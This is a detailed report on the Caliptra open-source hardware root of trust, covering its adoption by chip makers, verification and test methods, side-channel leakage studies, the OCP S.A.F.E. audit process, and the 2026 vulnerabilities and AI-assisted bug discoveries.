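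In December 2025, ABI Research, a technology analysis firm, wrote that none of the vendors had announced individual product lines using Caliptra, though it expected adoption to speed up in 2026. It described Marvell and Nuvoton only as "implied adopters". It said NVIDIA has its own proprietary root of trust for each chip family and wants to remain able to use either that or Caliptra. ABI's account is hard to reconcile with the "widespread adoption" that Mains reported for the same year, unless most of that adoption was in chips whose makers hadn't disclosed it.

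But ABI's remark was probably too broad, because at least two smaller companies have products with Caliptra. Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its Trusted Control/Compute Unit, a chip that handles security and management for a server. Caliptra works alongside Axiado's own Secure Vault, which handles secure boot, updates and recovery. Caliptra measures the vault's firmware before the vault runs it, so the customer gets an independent record of the firmware the vault started with.

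The second product is ASPEED's AST2700, a controller that lets operators manage a server remotely. ServeTheHome, a server hardware site, reported that the chip adds root-of-trust features with Caliptra. In 2026, a code change for QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, added support for starting the AST2700 from a Caliptra manifest, including on its A1 and A2 revisions. This is good evidence that engineers are writing firmware for the chip, but it doesn't show how many servers contain it.

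StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice*, published in July 2026, describes an improved root of trust in AMD's latest server processor, with post-quantum algorithms and RSA-4K signatures, but its summary of the security features doesn't name Caliptra. Caliptra's release page doesn't list RSA as a feature, so at least part of what StorageReview describes is probably AMD's own technology. Venice could still include Caliptra in passive mode alongside that technology. Without a statement from AMD, it's unclear whether the company has kept or dropped the commitment in the specification.

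Axiado's and ASPEED's chips manage servers. They are evidence that companies outside the founding group can build Caliptra into a product, but they don't show that Caliptra is in the CPUs and AI accelerators that process customers' data.

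## Checking the code: tests, outside audits and vulnerability reports

A company that builds Caliptra into a chip unchanged inherits any mistakes in it, and those in the RTL and ROM are permanent once the chip is made. The project runs several layers of tests to find mistakes before manufacture, and outside auditors and researchers have examined parts of the code.

### Tests, simulation and proofs

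Antmicro described the first layer, for the VeeR processor core, in its 2023 account for the CHIPS Alliance. Each proposed change starts an automatic run in which Verible, a free tool, checks the formatting and coding style. Other tests check what the processor does. One runs random instruction sequences on both a simulation of the RTL and a separate reference simulator, and compares the two after every instruction. Any difference suggests a mistake in one of them.

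VeeR does division in the background and cancels it if a later instruction overwrites the result, which caused false alarms in this comparison. Antmicro prevented them with a script that inserts idle instructions so that the division can finish. As a result, these tests never exercise a cancelled division.

Another test connected an ordinary debugger to a simulation of the complete design. It revealed a disconnected bus that kept the debugger from reaching the chip's peripherals.

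Engineers judge how thorough such tests are by their coverage. Line coverage is the share of the code that ran during the tests, and functional coverage is the share of planned situations that occurred. Neither helps much in finding a missing security check, because the missing check has no lines to run and the engineers may not have thought of the situation that requires it.

Outsiders can repeat some of this work for free. Ecosyste.ms' *caliptra-rtl*, a copy of the project's hands-on guide from March 2025, lists the tools for each step:

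| Check | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Basic "smoke" tests of the whole core | Verilator, a free simulator, and a script from the project |
| Larger test benches for the core and six of its blocks | Commercial verification components from Mentor and Avery |
| Lint checks for suspicious RTL | Commercial tools from Synopsys and Real Intent |
| Checks on signals that cross between clocks or reset zones | Commercial tools from Siemens (Questa) and Real Intent |

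The larger benches use the Universal Verification Methodology (UVM), the chip industry's usual framework for building tests. In 2023 Antmicro wrote that free tools alone could not run UVM benches. Its interim solution was for the project to run the commercial tools on its own machines and publish only the results, such as a pass or a coverage figure.

The tests that lowRISC, Google and Microsoft added for version 2.2 may reduce the need for commercial tools. According to the CHIPS Alliance, they cover VeeR and individual blocks, including the AES encryption engine and the random number generator. They use open-source tools and constrained-random testing, which generates random inputs within set rules. The alliance doesn't say whether the new tests run entirely on free simulators, the most important question for an outsider who wants to run them.

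Unlike simulation, formal proof covers every possible input, but it checks only the properties that engineers have written down. The CHIPS Alliance document index lists proofs for the elliptic-curve block, which Caliptra uses for signatures. It lists only test descriptions for the SHA-256, SHA-512 and HMAC blocks.

The index also includes guides for running the core and the subsystem on an FPGA. The design runs much faster on an FPGA than in simulation, so engineers can run the real firmware on it for longer. Outsiders can follow the guides if they buy a suitable board. But an FPGA has a different physical structure from the finished chip, so tests on it can't show how well that chip resists physical attacks.

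### Power leakage in Adams Bridge

A circuit can pass all these tests and still leak secrets through its power use. Adams Bridge, the post-quantum accelerator, uses masking and shuffling to defend against this. Masking splits a secret value into random parts, so that the power used at any moment reveals little about the whole. Shuffling varies the order of operations, so that an attacker doesn't know which measurement belongs to which operation.

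*Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (Iskander and Kirah, 2026) examines the inverse number-theoretic transform, a step in the polynomial arithmetic behind both ML-DSA and ML-KEM. Masking makes a circuit larger, and Adams Bridge masks one layer of this step and relies on shuffling for the others. To shuffle a layer, the circuit picks a random starting point and then proceeds in a fixed sequence, which allows only 64 orders. A full shuffle of 64 operations would allow about 2^296 orders.

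They also simulated the RTL and applied a standard leakage test, which compares power traces for fixed and random inputs. The masked round failed: its test statistic reached 5.98 with 1,000 traces of each kind and 13.18 with 10,000, above the usual limit of 4.5. Earlier versions of the paper reported a pass, but the pair reversed that result after correcting the test inputs. The measured round also includes an unmasked stage, so the failure doesn't show that the masking itself is faulty.

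The paper's attack results are more limited. Iskander and Kirah calculate a 37-bit gap between the designers' model of an attack and their own, but say that this does not reduce the attacker's total work and that they recovered no key. In a separate simulation, an inference algorithm recovered every secret coefficient in the ML-KEM transform once the signal-to-noise ratio multiplied by the number of traces reached 3,000. Iskander and Kirah measured a ratio of 0.0027 per trace, so this would take about 1.1 million traces (3,000 / 0.0027). They put a typical evaluation laboratory's budget at 100 to 10,000 traces.

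Other work points to the same weakness. *Machine-Checked Cardinality Bounds for Masked Barrett Reduction* (2026), part of the same research programme, traces it to a control signal in the RTL that turns masking on only in the first of four rounds. *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026) summarises two analyses by other researchers of the accelerator's first release. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh reported results from a power-analysis attack on the ML-DSA circuit, and Saarinen reviewed the RTL and found that the design doesn't split the signing key into masked parts.

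In *Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware*, Iskander and Kirah (2026) tried to prove that the masking works where the design applies it. Their tool flagged 363 wires in one ML-KEM module and proved 198 of them secure against the simplest class of attack. The other 165 are possible leaks for the designers to examine, and some may be harmless.

Together, the studies are good evidence that the protection is partial, but weaker evidence that an attacker could extract a key from a finished chip. An integrator whose customers worry about physical attacks should test its own chips against them, because the result also depends on the chip's layout and manufacturing process.

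### How an OCP S.A.F.E. review works

OCP launched S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement) in 2023 so that data-centre operators would not each have to commission their own review of the same device. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe the process from the point of view of NCC Group, an approved reviewer:

1. The vendor supplies design documents, schematics and access to its engineers. The reviewer checks the vendor's threat model, a description of what an attacker might try, or writes one if none exists.
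2. The two sides settle the scope. Scope 1 looks for vulnerabilities within a component, Scope 2 adds the interactions between components, and Scope 3 adds resistance to physical attacks.
3. The reviewer examines the product and gives the vendor a detailed private report.
4. The vendor fixes what it chooses to fix, and the reviewer tests the fixes.
5. If the vendor asks, the reviewer writes a short report, which goes into OCP's public GitHub repository.

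Nothing from the review becomes public unless the vendor requests it. The vendor must publish the short report to claim S.A.F.E. endorsement for that combination of product and firmware. The reviewer can refuse to write the report if the vendor withheld information needed for the review. Buyers therefore can't tell whether a product without a published report had a bad review, an unfinished one or none.

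A published report can also contain unfixed problems, because S.A.F.E. has no pass or fail. In January 2026 OCP added a set of requirements named S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices). According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article promoting Keysight's review service, S.O.L.I.D. names Caliptra as the preferred root of trust for server platforms. It also requires a root of trust to resist fault injection and side-channel attacks. Using Caliptra doesn't guarantee that a chip meets this requirement, because the integrator supplies much of the physical protection.

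### The 2023 audit and what came after

Caliptra went through S.A.F.E. early. Microsoft hired NCC Group to review version 0.9 of the ROM, the FMC and the runtime firmware in August and September 2023. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the review (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023, *Caliptra Security Assessment*). The RTL was out of scope, though the auditors consulted it and briefly checked the elliptic-curve block. NCC Group had also helped to create S.A.F.E., according to its *Public Report* (2023).

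The auditors reported 26 findings: two high-risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational. They retested the fixes in October and found one new medium-risk problem, which the total includes. Their summary describes every finding as fixed, but their table marks one informational finding as a risk the project accepted.

One of the high-risk findings was in the ROM. Caliptra shared a hashing engine with the host chip, and the lock meant to stop them from using it at the same time was incomplete. A malicious host chip could interfere so that Caliptra verified a clean firmware image but loaded a malicious one. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The second high-risk finding was in the code that manages identities for other parts of the chip, where a change to one identity could affect the keys of another.

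Kisliakov and colleagues praised Caliptra's use of Rust, a programming language whose compiler prevents most memory errors. Rust lets programmers suspend some of that protection in blocks marked "unsafe". Caliptra had hundreds of these blocks, too many to review in the time available, so the auditors concentrated on those an attacker could reach from outside. They found only one low-risk memory error.

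The auditors were less satisfied with the defences against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip to make it skip an instruction. Programmers had to add the protection to each sensitive function by hand, and had missed some. The auditors recommended hardware defences, such as voltage sensors, because software defences only make attacks succeed less often.

The audit was useful because it came before version 1.0, when the project could still change the ROM freely. But it also predates version 2, which added a second controller, new cryptography and a different way of loading firmware. The CHIPS Alliance's document index lists only one security assessment report, and there doesn't seem to be a published audit of the RTL or of version 2. In 2025 the CHIPS Alliance planned to have the control unit's development kit audited and to support compliance with S.A.F.E. A buyer should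 look in OCP's repository for a report on the exact version in the product.

### The vulnerabilities of 2026

The CVE Program, which runs the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, has authorised the Caliptra project to issue CVE numbers for its own components. Researchers can send reports to a dedicated address at the CHIPS Alliance. OpenPRoT's *psirt security policy* derives from Caliptra's, so Caliptra probably handles reports in a similar way. OpenPRoT asks researchers not to report vulnerabilities in public issues or pull requests. Members of its technical committee investigate each report and may assign a CVE number. An embargo policy covers the period before details become public.

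The project published five CVEs between June and August 2026, all in the ROM or the mutable firmware, not the RTL. The most severe, recorded in the open vulnerability database OSV as *CVE-2026-5818* (2026), affects updates to the control unit's firmware while the chip keeps running. Caliptra's runtime firmware mishandled the result of a check, so an attacker could bypass verification of the new firmware.

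OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026) describes commands that accepted memory addresses without checking them, which let a privileged local attacker put Caliptra out of service. OSV's *CVE-2026-6458* (2026) describes an encryption function that attaches a tag to reveal tampering. In some uses the tag didn't cover the first part of the data, so someone could alter that part unnoticed. OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) reports that a token issued to unlock one chip's debugging features could also unlock those of another chip under the same signing authority, but the attacker would need access to the chip maker's signing service.

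The fifth, OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), is a flaw in how the ROM loads updates.

| CVE | Affected versions | Severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5818 | Runtime firmware 2.0.0–2.0.1 and 2.1.0 | 7.2, high |
| CVE-2026-7328 | Runtime firmware 2.1.0 | 6.8, medium |
| CVE-2026-11835 | ROM 2.1.0–2.1.1 | 5.7, medium |
| CVE-2026-6458 | Runtime firmware 2.0.0–2.0.1 and 2.1.0 | Medium |
| CVE-2026-11836 | ROM 2.0.0–2.0.2 and 2.1.0–2.1.1; firmware 2.0.0–2.0.1 and 2.1.0 | 1.8, low |

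These versions come from the text of the advisories. A company that relies on an automatic scanner should check the versions by hand, because OSV's machine-readable fields sometimes differ from the text. For CVE-2026-11835, the fields list ROM 2.1.1 as both the last affected version and the fixed one. For CVE-2026-5818, they list firmware 2.0.1 as fixed, although the text lists it as affected.

CVEs also cover only some of the security fixes. *Mjolnir* reviewed the 295 changes made after the release of firmware 2.1.0 and identified 34 security-relevant bugs in that version. Five had CVEs, maintainers had fixed 22 without one, and seven were hardening measures, such as erasing secrets from memory after use. Some of the 22 might not merit an advisory because they were in unfinished features or were extra precautions. Even so, an integrator that reads only the CVEs will miss most of the fixes.

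### CVE-2026-11835, before and after manufacture

In subsystem mode, Caliptra can restart into new firmware without a full reset of the chip. The ROM verifies the new image in memory outside Caliptra, then loads it. ROM 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 didn't check that the image was in the memory area the chip's designers had set aside for this. An attacker could therefore use a different area and change the image after the ROM had verified it.

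This is the same kind of gap between check and use that NCC Group found in 2023 in a different part of the ROM. It's a particular problem for a root of trust because attestation still reports the hash of the original image, so a remote customer would see the expected measurement from a chip running altered firmware. Caliptra derives its signing key from that measurement, so the altered firmware would presumably get the genuine key too.

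The score is medium because the attacker must already control the control unit's firmware, and the chip must have unprotected memory that both the control unit and Caliptra can access. But the control unit runs the chip maker's own code, and Caliptra is supposed to report accurately even when other firmware on the chip cannot be trusted.

Before manufacture, the remedy is fairly simple. An integrator should use a ROM later than 2.1.1 and confirm that it contains the fix. The integrator should also review the other ROM changes made since its chosen release, whether or not they have CVEs, and restrict which parts of the chip can write to the memory where firmware is temporarily held. Testing the complete chip design on an FPGA can show whether the restriction works.

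After manufacture, the maker can still make the attack harder by keeping the control unit's firmware patched and, if the hardware allows, closing off the exposed memory. *Mjolnir* lists a runtime firmware file among the files involved in the flaw, so the maker should ask the project whether newer runtime firmware blocks part of the attack. The maker should also tell customers which ROM its chips contain, because the attestation report can't reveal this attack.

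The three CVEs that affect only runtime firmware are easier to handle because the maker can install a fixed version. Customers should then reject the old version's measurement, since the security version number may not rule that version out.

### More findings from automated tools

Caspia (2026), a company that sells tools for finding security flaws in RTL, announced in May that its analysis of Caliptra had produced 10 critical and more than 50 high-priority findings. It described only one type, in which the encoding of a controller's states makes it easier for an attacker to force a jump into a protected state. The announcement also advertised the tool. Caspia said it was sharing the results with "appropriate contacts in the industry", but did not say whether the Caliptra project had confirmed any of them. Until the project or an independent reviewer does, the findings are best treated as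 possible flaws to investigate.

The findings in *Mjolnir* have better support. Its tool uses some AI agents to look for bugs and others to challenge the results, then tries to reproduce each bug as a test in the project's own software. Maintainers confirmed 37 findings in Caliptra's runtime firmware as previously unknown security-relevant bugs, though the same bug may appear more than once across the tool's nine runs. They confirmed another nine in the control unit's ROM and communication code. The paper withholds the details until the projects have fixed the bugs.

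The counts depend on what a reviewer considers a bug. When two or more maintainers judged the same finding, they agreed only 51% of the time, mainly because one gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the flaw by itself. The tool also missed at least half of the 34 known bugs in the researchers' test, finding 10 with one AI model and 17 with another.

A scan of the runtime firmware cost about $8 to $180, depending on the model, and the tool's code is public. Outsiders, including attackers, can therefore afford a kind of review that used to require a team of specialists.

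### Does the record favour open review?

Caliptra's supporters can fairly argue that this is how open review should work. Researchers found flaws in published code, and the project fixed them and listed the affected versions. Because the history of changes is public, *Mjolnir* could count even the fixes that had no advisory. Customers of a proprietary root of trust usually can't make such a count, so a shorter list of known flaws for such a product wouldn't show that it was safer.

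But several of the finders were close to the project. An early prototype of the *Mjolnir* tool found CVE-2026-7328, and four of the paper's five authors did the work while at Google, a founder of Caliptra. These discoveries are evidence that well-funded review by people who know the design finds flaws, but weaker evidence that strangers will find them just because they can read the code.

The record also shows weaknesses in the earlier checks. Three of the 34 bugs were gaps between check and use, a type the project had known about since 2023, and five were missing checks on who may issue a command. At least ten were in ROM code. Publishing a ROM flaw after release helps the next chip but also alerts attackers to a permanent weakness in any chip already made with that ROM. No chip maker seems to have said publicly whether it manufactured chips with ROM 2.1.0 or 2.1.1, so CVE-2026-11835 could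 cause no practical harm or could remain in data centres for years.
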